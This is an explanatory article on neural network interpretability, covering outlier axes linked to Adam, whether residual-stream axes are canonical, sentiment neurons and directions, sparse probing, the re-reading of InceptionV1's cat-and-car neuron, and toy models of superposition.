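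They then eliminated possible causes one at a time. To test normalisation, they replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't depend on the axes. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were at least as extreme. They also found that rotating all the weights of the trained model barely changed its performance. This was evidence against the suggestion that keeping large and small values on separate axes might be useful because computers store numbers with limited precision.

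Next, they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared after the rotation, on the axes in which the layers computed. In another model, each layer had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed essentially as well as the original. A transformer can therefore work without special axes in its stream, and something about training produces them as a side effect.

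### The Adam optimiser

The remaining possible cause was Adam, which most developers use, in some variant, to adjust a transformer's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how steeply the error changes with that weight. Adam also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the change to that weight by the square root of this average. Adam therefore makes relatively larger changes to weights with small gradients.

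Adam depends on the axes because it scales each coordinate of the gradient separately. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). SGD steps along (3, 4) however we rotate the space. Adam divides each number by its own size and steps along (1, 1). If we rotate the space so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates instead of (1, 1).

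Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested this directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. They report that excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, which limited the comparison to a very small model.

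Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was also worse at predicting text, so better models might simply have more outliers. To address this, they built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its running averages. Together with a small change to the attention layers, it brought kurtosis down to about 3 without making the model worse. This is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes, rather than the quality of the trained model, causes the outliers.

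An outlier axis doesn't have to represent a concept. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same axes have extreme values whatever the text, and suspect that these axes don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers do have a function. Normalisation divides by the vector's overall size, so a model can use one huge value to shrink all the others. The two accounts are compatible. With RMSNorm, a large component along any direction would have this effect, and Adam would explain why it ends up on an axis. Kurtosis can't settle the question, because it doesn't detect a large component that lies between the axes.

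### What the axes respond to

Outliers concern the size of the numbers on an axis. Whether the ordinary axes respond to anything in particular is a separate question. In November 2026, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three used a different architecture, Mamba.

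They compared each model's residual stream with another model's stream, brain activity, and linguistic properties. For each unit of a target, such as one axis of the other model, they found the single axis whose activations correlated with it most strongly on a training set. They then measured each pair's correlation on new material and averaged the results over all the target's units. They left out the first token of each sentence because its very large activations in most models had inflated the results.

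Then they rotated the model's axes gradually from their native positions to random ones, as Network Dissection had done with AlexNet. They also used gradient descent on training material to learn the rotation that gave the highest average correlation, then tested it on new material.

The comparison between models used 627 sentences and matched Pythia-160M, a small research model, with each of the others. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference was small, but native axes gave the higher correlation in every pair. A second Pythia-160M, trained from different random starting weights, matched the first better than any other model did, with a correlation of 0.30. Rotation lowered this correlation by about as much as it did for the other models.

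The brain data came from two experiments in which people read the same sentences in a scanner. Correlations with single voxels in the brain's language areas were much lower, partly because such recordings are noisy, but native axes again did better. For the linguistic properties, de Varda and colleagues used sets of correct and incorrect sentences or words, and people's ratings of word meanings.

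| Target | Native minus random correlation | Comparisons or models where native was better |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.011 (0.065 against 0.054) | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.019 (0.071 against 0.052) | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
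| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of words by sense, such as sight or taste | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words by emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The learned rotation beat the native axes for all 12 models on every target. The gap was large when the targets were other models or linguistic properties, and smaller when the target was brain activity. De Varda and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that native axes do better than random ones but far worse than optimal ones. They call the native axes "partially canonical".

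The learned rotation has an advantage over the native axes because it is fitted to the target. De Varda and colleagues worried that it might do better only by choosing different axes for each linguistic task, so they fitted a single rotation to all 16 tasks at once. It did about as well as the separate rotations, with average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. This is not very surprising, since the tasks involve only 23 quantities and the streams have hundreds of axes or more. But it shows that the stream contains directions that track these properties well, and that most of these directions don't lie along a native axis.

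The native axes have another advantage over random ones. When de Varda and colleagues predicted a linguistic property from all the axes together, a few axes carried more of the total weight in the native orientation than after a random rotation in every model. The invented word vectors show how rotation can spread weight over more axes. Reading gender takes one nonzero weight in the original version, (0, 1), and two in the rotated version, (0.8, 0.6). De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating a property on fewer axes may reduce interference between properties, but they didn't test this.

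The effect mostly develops during training. The comparison covered pairs of Pythia models at five sizes and 29 points in training. Before training, native axes matched only 0.003 better than random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. By the end, the difference averaged 0.014, and most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

Yamins and Nayebi's argument for why networks should share units relies on elementwise nonlinear functions, so it doesn't explain this. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may again be involved, because it separately adjusts each weight through which an MLP neuron writes to the stream. If an axis gets most of its input from a few neurons, it may come to respond to the same things they do. Different models with similar MLP neurons would then have streams with similar axes, but nobody has tested this yet.

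*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights, compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If those rotations were completely random, the models' native axes would match no better than rotated ones. De Varda and colleagues found that native axes do match better, but only slightly (0.27 against 0.25), so a view close to the original one could still be right.

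An axis can be clearly special without having a single meaning. Suppose an axis has a correlation of 0.3 with whether a sentence is about food and also 0.3 with whether the sentence is in the past tense, while a random direction typically has a correlation of 0.1 with either. The axis is special for both properties, so a high value doesn't show which one caused it. De Varda and colleagues make this distinction. They tested whether an axis carries more information about a target than a random direction does, which is a much weaker requirement than responding to only one thing.

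They also note that in image networks and in the brain's sensory areas, native axes come much closer to the best rotation. One explanation they offer is that a language model's stream has to hold grammar, word meaning and the wider context in the same set of numbers, leaving less room for each to have its own axis. They don't know whether the difference comes from today's language models or from language itself.

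## Sentiment: a concept found as one neuron and as one direction

Most of the linguistic properties that de Varda and colleagues tested don't lie along a single axis of a transformer's residual stream. But in 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in an older kind of language model that tracked sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). Other researchers later found a direction for sentiment in transformers.

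### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte. The training used no sentiment labels.

The network was recurrent, which means that it keeps a memory and updates it after every character. The memory consisted of 4,096 numbers, one per unit. In this type of network, an LSTM, the update for each unit is roughly

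new value = (keep gate × old value) + (write gate × new content)

Each unit has its own gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step.

To see what the memory contained, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a linear classifier on the final value of every unit. One unit stood out in the classifier's weights. On film reviews from IMDB, this unit's values formed two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment.

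They also changed the unit's value while the network was writing. The network writes a review one character at a time, reading each character back in before choosing the next. When they held the unit at 1, it wrote positive reviews, including one that began "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money, though some also contained positive sentences. They gave examples rather than a success rate, but the unit clearly influenced what the network wrote.

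They called it an open question why sentiment ended up in one unit. Sentiment probably helps a great deal in predicting the text of a review, which would explain why the network learned it, but not why it lies on an axis. They suggested that the gates might be responsible, since gates act on each unit separately. If sentiment shared a unit with something short-lived, such as the position within a word, one keep gate would have to control how long both stayed in memory. They also trained the network with Adam, which may have contributed, given its effect on the axes of transformers.

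### Other units that carry sentiment

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the same network's memory, with and without the sentiment unit. These are their accuracies, in percent, on four sets of reviews:

| Units given to the classifier | SST (film) | MR (film) | CR (products) | IMDB (film) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
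| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving the unit out never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and on SST it slightly improved the classifier. Some other units, used alone, were almost as accurate as the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone.

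So the small gap that Radford and colleagues found means that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit already provides. They may still carry information about sentiment, just as a second thermometer in a room adds little to the first but would be enough on its own.

However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's inputs, after the network had processed the review. The unit was still active during processing, and at each step of an LSTM, every unit can draw on the others. Some of the other units may therefore have got their information from the sentiment unit.

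Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final memory depends heavily on how a text ends. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST review, a classifier using all the units fell to 52% accuracy, while one using each unit's average over the whole review stayed at 89%. For a short text, the network's final memory is therefore closer to the sentiment of the last few words than to that of the whole review.

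### The sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for sentiment in the residual streams of several transformers. They wrote short film reviews from a template, varying the adjective and verb, and recorded the residual stream vector at the adjective. They then computed a sentiment direction from these vectors in five ways.

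The simplest way to find the direction was to subtract the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The second was to sort the vectors into two clusters without using the labels and take the difference between the clusters' centres. The third used the first principal component, and the fourth used the weights of a linear classifier. The fifth, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction along which swapping values between a positive and a negative review changes the model's predictions most, rather than one that separates the vectors.

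In the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.999, while their cosines with a random direction were below 0.02. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods all find noisy versions of the same direction. That is reasonable for this model, although a cosine of 0.70 means an angle of about 45 degrees. The agreement was weaker in some other models. In StableLM-3B, the lowest cosine was 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees, which is much closer than chance but too wide to call the two directions the same.

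Directions that are similarly good for reading sentiment can differ in how well they control it. In Pythia-1.4B, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from SST and swapped their values along a sentiment direction in one layer. This reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases with the direction from distributed alignment search, compared with 16.8% with the classifier's direction, 14.8% with the clustering direction and 0.6% with a random one.

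They then removed (ablated) the information along the direction by replacing the value along it with its average at every token and in every layer of Pythia-2.8B. They left the rest of the vector unchanged. They used only SST reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and guessing would have given 50%. Ablation reduced accuracy to 62%, and to 57% in a similar test on full-length IMDB reviews. Ablating random directions in SST changed accuracy by less than 1%. The model therefore relied heavily, but not completely, on this one direction. Much of the relevant information was on punctuation, and ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on SST to 82%.

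All of this is consistent with the sentiment neuron. Tigges and colleagues point out that a sentiment neuron is evidence that sentiment is represented linearly, since a neuron is a direction. The LSTM's gates favor representing sentiment along a single neuron's axis, and the residual stream has no such gates.

Tigges and colleagues found that a few individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 small also write to the sentiment direction, with output vectors unusually close to it. One is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". These few examples suggest that sentiment can be a direction in the residual stream while single neurons respond to particular expressions of it.

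### Probes limited to k neurons

The LSTM and the transformers differ in too many ways to show whether a concept can be read as well from one neuron as from a direction. That requires comparing the two in the same layer, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* using sparse probing. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. Their probes were linear, meaning they used a weighted sum of activations, like Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations of AlexNet units. A k-sparse probe has at most k nonzero weights, so it uses a single neuron when k = 1 and can use any direction when k equals the number of neurons in the layer. Trying values in between shows how many neurons a probe needs before adding more stops helping.

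Choosing the k neurons is difficult because a layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which make about 134 million pairs and over 700 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing. A very simple one ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept. It did almost as well as a slow method designed to find the best set.

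They applied sparse probing to the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts, over 100 in all, included languages, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people, such as their occupation. They scored each probe with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds):

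F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a text has 160 French tokens and a probe labels 100 tokens as French, 80 of them correctly, the probe has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62.

A well-chosen single neuron reached an average F1 of 0.83 across models and concepts, using the best layer for each. Eight well-chosen neurons reached about 0.9, depending on the selection method. One random neuron reached 0.57, and eight random neurons reached 0.76. Single neurons were therefore much better than chance for the average concept, but adding a few more usually helped.

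### The French neuron and "social security"

Some concepts seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that was active on French text and almost nothing else, and similar neurons for other languages, programming languages and document types. One neuron in Pythia-1B was active on the word "return" only in Go code. The team checked these neurons token by token, because a neuron that responded only to French nouns could also have a high average activation over a French text.

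Even so, they were cautious about claiming that such a neuron has a single meaning. The French neuron also responded to French names in text in other languages, and a neuron could respond to something so rare that nobody has seen it yet.

Compound words gave a different result. For each of 21 phrases, such as "social security", the task was to distinguish the phrase from text with only one of its words, such as "social" followed by a different word. Many single neurons distinguished them almost perfectly, but in a much larger collection of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases.

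The summed output of several of these neurons can still identify the phrase. Suppose three neurons each output 2 for "social security", but the first also outputs 3 for "prime factors", the second 3 for "magnetic field" and the third 3 for "side effects". No threshold on a single neuron can isolate "social security", because each neuron responds more strongly to another phrase. But the three outputs add up to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for any of the others, since only one of these phrases can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

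In these early layers, the concept is thus a direction with weight on a few neurons, each of which it shares with other concepts (an example of superposition). The neuron axes still matter, since the best neurons in the early layers of Pythia-1B detected compound words better than the best directions from a random basis did.

The dedicated neurons for languages and other contexts were mostly in the middle layers. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but this varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some very simple properties, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can split a concept, for example by using different neurons for capital letters in abbreviations and in shouting.

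Splitting makes the results harder to interpret. If a probe needs five neurons to detect "athlete", each neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or each may respond to a different sport. The probe's score can be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what each neuron responds to.

### Sparse probing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many researchers were studying directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons. SAEs are separate networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 113 yes-or-no tasks, on which probes using these directions did no better overall than ordinary linear probes. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reported that a new type of SAE did only marginally better than older ones on the same tasks.

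Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used the 113 tasks to compare MLP neurons with the units of transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With k = 1, neurons scored between 0.81 and 0.86 in eight language models, and transcoder units between 0.76 and 0.85. Neurons had the higher average in every model, though the difference was only 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B. So for this fairly broad set of concepts, probes on single neurons work as well as probes on single learned directions.

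Two-word phrases were again the exception. On 1,500 of them, the best single neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the text that activated each chosen neuron most, it contained the right phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder units. The check is strict, since a neuron fails if even one other phrase activates it more. The transcoder result also depended on how the transcoder was trained, and was as low as 2.6% for one of them. Still, the check confirms that a probe can score very well on a neuron that mainly responds to something else.

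### Reading a concept and using it

Even if a concept can be read from one neuron, the network may also use others. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, and the next layer adds them up. A probe can read sentiment perfectly from any one of them. But setting one to zero only lowers the sum for positive text from 3 to 2, so the network still treats the text as positive.

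Forcing a neuron to an extreme value can change the answer even if the network relies on other neurons too. Setting one of the three neurons to −3 makes the sum for positive text −1. Radford and colleagues' experiment, which held the sentiment unit at a fixed value, therefore shows that the unit affects the network's writing, but it doesn't rule out that other units do too.

Gurnee and colleagues set the activations of the neurons they had found to zero to test whether the models used them. In Pythia-70M, which has 12,288 MLP neurons, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. That is a large effect for one neuron, but the model could still predict French. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 524,288 MLP neurons, removing one such context neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

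Some neurons let a probe read a person's gender, their occupation, or whether they were alive. Removing these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about the same facts. Either other neurons carried the same information, or the model had already computed the fact and these neurons merely responded to it.

Groups of neurons can have much larger effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. That is under 1% of the MLP neurons in even the smallest Pythia model.

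## InceptionV1: the neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Many of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for phrases such as "social security" also responded to unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic. The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. It appeared to respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and for years people cited it as a reason not to treat neurons as the basic units of a network. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made it famous argued that they had misread it.

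### Reading neurons and weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study a network as biologists study cells, by examining individual neurons and the weights between them. They called features the fundamental unit of neural networks and said that features correspond to directions. In practice they mostly worked with single neurons, and considered combinations of neurons when single ones were hard to interpret. Single neurons were a reasonable place to start because every neuron in InceptionV1 applies ReLU to a weighted sum, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

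They used the word "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, they found a neuron in layer mixed4c that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of the region it covers and wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons stand for can read from these weights how the network recognises a car.

They relied heavily on feature visualisation to find out what a neuron stands for. Szegedy and colleagues had searched a fixed set of photographs for those that most activated a unit. Feature visualisation instead creates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. It usually starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel slightly would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, they don't reveal whether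 the dog or the grass matters. A synthesised image can help settle this, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation.

Olah and colleagues checked these images against real photographs that activated the neuron, and they tested some neurons much more thoroughly. They tested the curve detectors in layer mixed3b on artificial curves drawn at many angles. They also rotated photographs and saw one detector's activation fall as the detector for the next angle became more active. They traced the weights into and out of the detectors, then set all the weights by hand, which produced detectors that behaved much like the originals.

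### The cat-and-car neuron

There was less evidence about the cat-and-car neuron, called 4e:55 because it is number 55 in layer mixed4e. Its visualisations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

One synthesised image can miss some of what activates a neuron, so researchers sometimes generate several and push them to differ. *What are polysemantic neurons?*, an explainer page, cites such varied images as evidence that the cats and cars this neuron responds to have no underlying similarity. Olah and colleagues also wrote that the neuron detects these separate things and "not some subtle shared feature".

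Neurons like this make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 relationships.

### Cars among the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues thought they could see how such mixtures arise. The car detector in mixed4c seemed to respond only to cars. They expected the next layer to contain another dedicated car detector, but the car signal went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network use fewer neurons. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

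Suppose the next layer has two dog neurons, which both output 2 for a dog, and the car detector feeds only the first. A dog gives (2, 2) and a car gives (2, 0), so the first neuron alone can't distinguish them. But a later neuron with weights 1 and −1 gets 2 − 2 = 0 for the dog and 2 − 0 = 2 for the car. This layer therefore represents "car" as a direction, which the later neuron reads, rather than as a single neuron.

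This circuit was more worrying than 4e:55 alone because the network already had a clean car neuron and then appeared to mix its signal with others. A neuron that mixes cats and cars might only mean that the network had not separated them. Olah and colleagues concluded from the circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate".

A polysemantic neuron isn't by itself evidence of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, the rotated word vectors spread gender over both axes but hold no more concepts than the originals. The car circuit was important because it seemed to show superposition itself.

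If networks work this way, looking at neurons one by one will miss many concepts. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone could "unfold" a network into one with a separate unit for each feature. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions, later became the main attempt to do so. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the observations that led the field away from neurons. The first is that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, and the earliest work it cites for this is *Zoom In*.

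### The 2026 re-reading

Nick Cammarata, second author on *Zoom In*, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata wrote that both famous examples were errors. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

The new explanation for the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, is that it detects V shapes. Cammarata found this, according to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The pointed face of a fox, a flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels make its weighted sum negative, which ReLU then turns into zero.

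On this account, the older visualisations did not show this because the procedure adds anything that raises the neuron's activation. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur slightly raise the activation of many neurons and appear in the image even when the neuron mainly responds to something else. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to stay closer to how real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what most suppresses the neuron.

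This is plausible, and Olah and colleagues had found similar cases. Some neurons that had puzzled them turned out to detect a concept no one had thought to look for, the boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, which is useful for finding the edges of objects against a blurred background. A V shape doesn't obviously explain the furry legs, though. A good test would be to show the network drawings of plain V shapes, without fur or metal, as Olah and colleagues did with curves. If those activate the neuron about as strongly as a cat's face does, the neuron is probably detecting the shape. If they activate it only weakly, it also depends on the fur and the metal, and the old description is partly right.

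According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and has two matching sides. Dogs dominated the visualisations because the training photographs contained so many of them. A car seen from the front also has two matching sides, which would explain why the car detector feeds these neurons.

More importantly, Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network reads a combination of dog neurons as a car. To store cars in such a combination, the network would need a later reader, like the neuron with weights 1 and −1 in the example. 高 writes that the car signal continues to later layers and reaches both car and dog circuits, which seems to contradict Cammarata's report. The accounts are compatible if later neurons use the "front-facing" neurons for that property alone, and get the difference between cars and dogs from elsewhere.

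If this is right, the circuit isn't an example of superposition. Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit they showed and "the only one I ever saw", and knows of no other published example. That is a serious problem for the argument in *Zoom In*, which generalised from this circuit, and a smaller one for superposition in general, which has other evidence behind it. That evidence also leaves open whether the network uses the combinations of neurons. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' probe could identify "social security" from the sum of three neurons, but this doesn't show whether later layers use that sum.

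### Retrained and shrunken networks

*Zoom In* concentrated on neurons that people could understand, but almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. Developers have since changed the design of image networks to help their deep layers learn. Cammarata found that with such changes, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

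Since the size and the data stayed the same, a shortage of neurons can't be the whole reason the original last layer was so hard to read. Engineering choices matter too, as they did with batch normalisation in AlexNet. But the 99 to 100% figure is for the improved network. Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for cars of many kinds, where a large one has separate neurons for particular cars. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of neurons, the small versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures instead.

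In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, the layer with the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to many kinds of round shapes.

Merging related things is a sensible way to use ten neurons, and the result counts against the idea that a crowded layer has to mix things at random. But it doesn't rule out superposition in those ten neurons. For example, one neuron might respond at 3 to curves bending left or right, while another, mainly for round shapes, responds at 1 to the left bend and 2 to the right. Each neuron has a simple description, but their combined activations, (3, 1) or (3, 2), still show which way the curve bends. To test whether the network had given up the distinction,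 one could train a probe on all ten activations to predict the angle, then check whether later neurons use the same combination.

Sparse autoencoders have given mixed results on this kind of network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same network as *Zoom In* and reports that they can split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into parts with fewer meanings. But 高 reports that Cammarata found the learned features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Neither result settles whether the original neurons were arbitrary mixtures. For example, a neuron that detects V shapes could also split neatly into "fox face" and "car front".

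### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that, and so on during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains "iy", and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic and miss that "diy" connects them.

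高 illustrates this with a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers. The neuron might also respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs that appear in photographs of flower fields, and even green broccoli.

Cammarata says the idea goes back to a forgotten subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues published in 2021. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, and found neurons that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the superhero Spider-Man, who looks nothing like a spider but shares the name. Cammarata hadn't yet watched neurons grow over training. He has since done so, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. In retrained copies of the original InceptionV1, even the least readable neurons he could find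 had spread to reasonably related subjects.

In superposition, a network can put almost any two concepts in the same neuron as long as they don't interfere, so knowing one of them tells you little about the other. Recursive generalization instead predicts that each new concept is close to one the neuron already detects, so copies of the model saved during training should show the neuron acquiring "diy" before "do it yourself".

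People can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Cats lead to whiskers, whiskers to bristles, bristles to brushes and brushes to car washes. A chain is good evidence if someone proposes it from the neuron's behaviour early in training and the neuron then starts responding to each successive link. It is much weaker evidence if someone works it out from the neuron's final behaviour. One could measure how much weaker by shuffling the lists of things that neurons respond to, so that each list mixes things from several neurons, and counting how often people find an equally convincing chain.

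### What counts as one concept

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues admired a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. They did not treat these multiple triggers as a problem, because they counted a dog's head in any pose as a single concept. They described polysemantic neurons as a special case of neurons that respond to several different things. Neuron 4e:55 counts as polysemantic because they judged cats and cars to be unrelated. If "V-shaped" is an acceptable concept, the neuron has one meaning, with no change in its activations.

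A commenter on *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* made the related point that a network's concepts needn't be ones people already know. For example, a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system would look like a jumble to someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics. This is true, but it makes it very hard to prove that a neuron is an arbitrary mixture, because the things it responds to might always share a concept that no one has thought of.

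Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on such choices. The essay's estimate for one language model is that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. That figure changes with what counts as "one thing" and how many of the weaker activations are included. Cammarata thinks the exact figure matters less than why things share a neuron.

Random directions would still be a useful comparison. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in most of those too, so a high share of readable neurons is more impressive if random directions in the same layer score much lower. A good description should also predict how the neuron responds to new images. "V shapes" does this well if it leads someone to expect the neuron to respond to fireboats before they see any fireboat images.

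Even if the re-reading is completely right, it doesn't mean there is a neuron for every concept a person cares about. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, its activation still doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car, so a person who wants to know has to look at another neuron or a combination of neurons. Cammarata mainly argues that neurons are the natural parts for understanding how a network works, and directions could still be better for detecting a concept chosen in advance.

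Published reactions were mostly to the essay as a whole. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work interesting but no great change to the overall picture. None of these objections, as the article gives them, is about V shapes or front-facing dogs. The technical work that followed in November concerned language models, both in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), and in a critical reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Cammarata has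 said that some readers took the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

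## Toy networks: more concepts than neurons

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in InceptionV1, so nobody can count them to check whether they outnumber its neurons. To study superposition, researchers use toy networks, where they choose the concepts and can see how the network represents each one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues used such networks to show that training can produce superposition and to find out when a concept still gets its own neuron.

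### Compressing a list of concepts

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per concept. Each number is 0 (the concept is absent) with probability S, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call S the sparsity. The network has to compress the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per concept. Column Wᵢ is the direction of concept i, so h is the sum of the directions of all the concepts that are on, each multiplied by its strength. To reconstruct concept i, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

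L = the sum of Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over every concept i and every input

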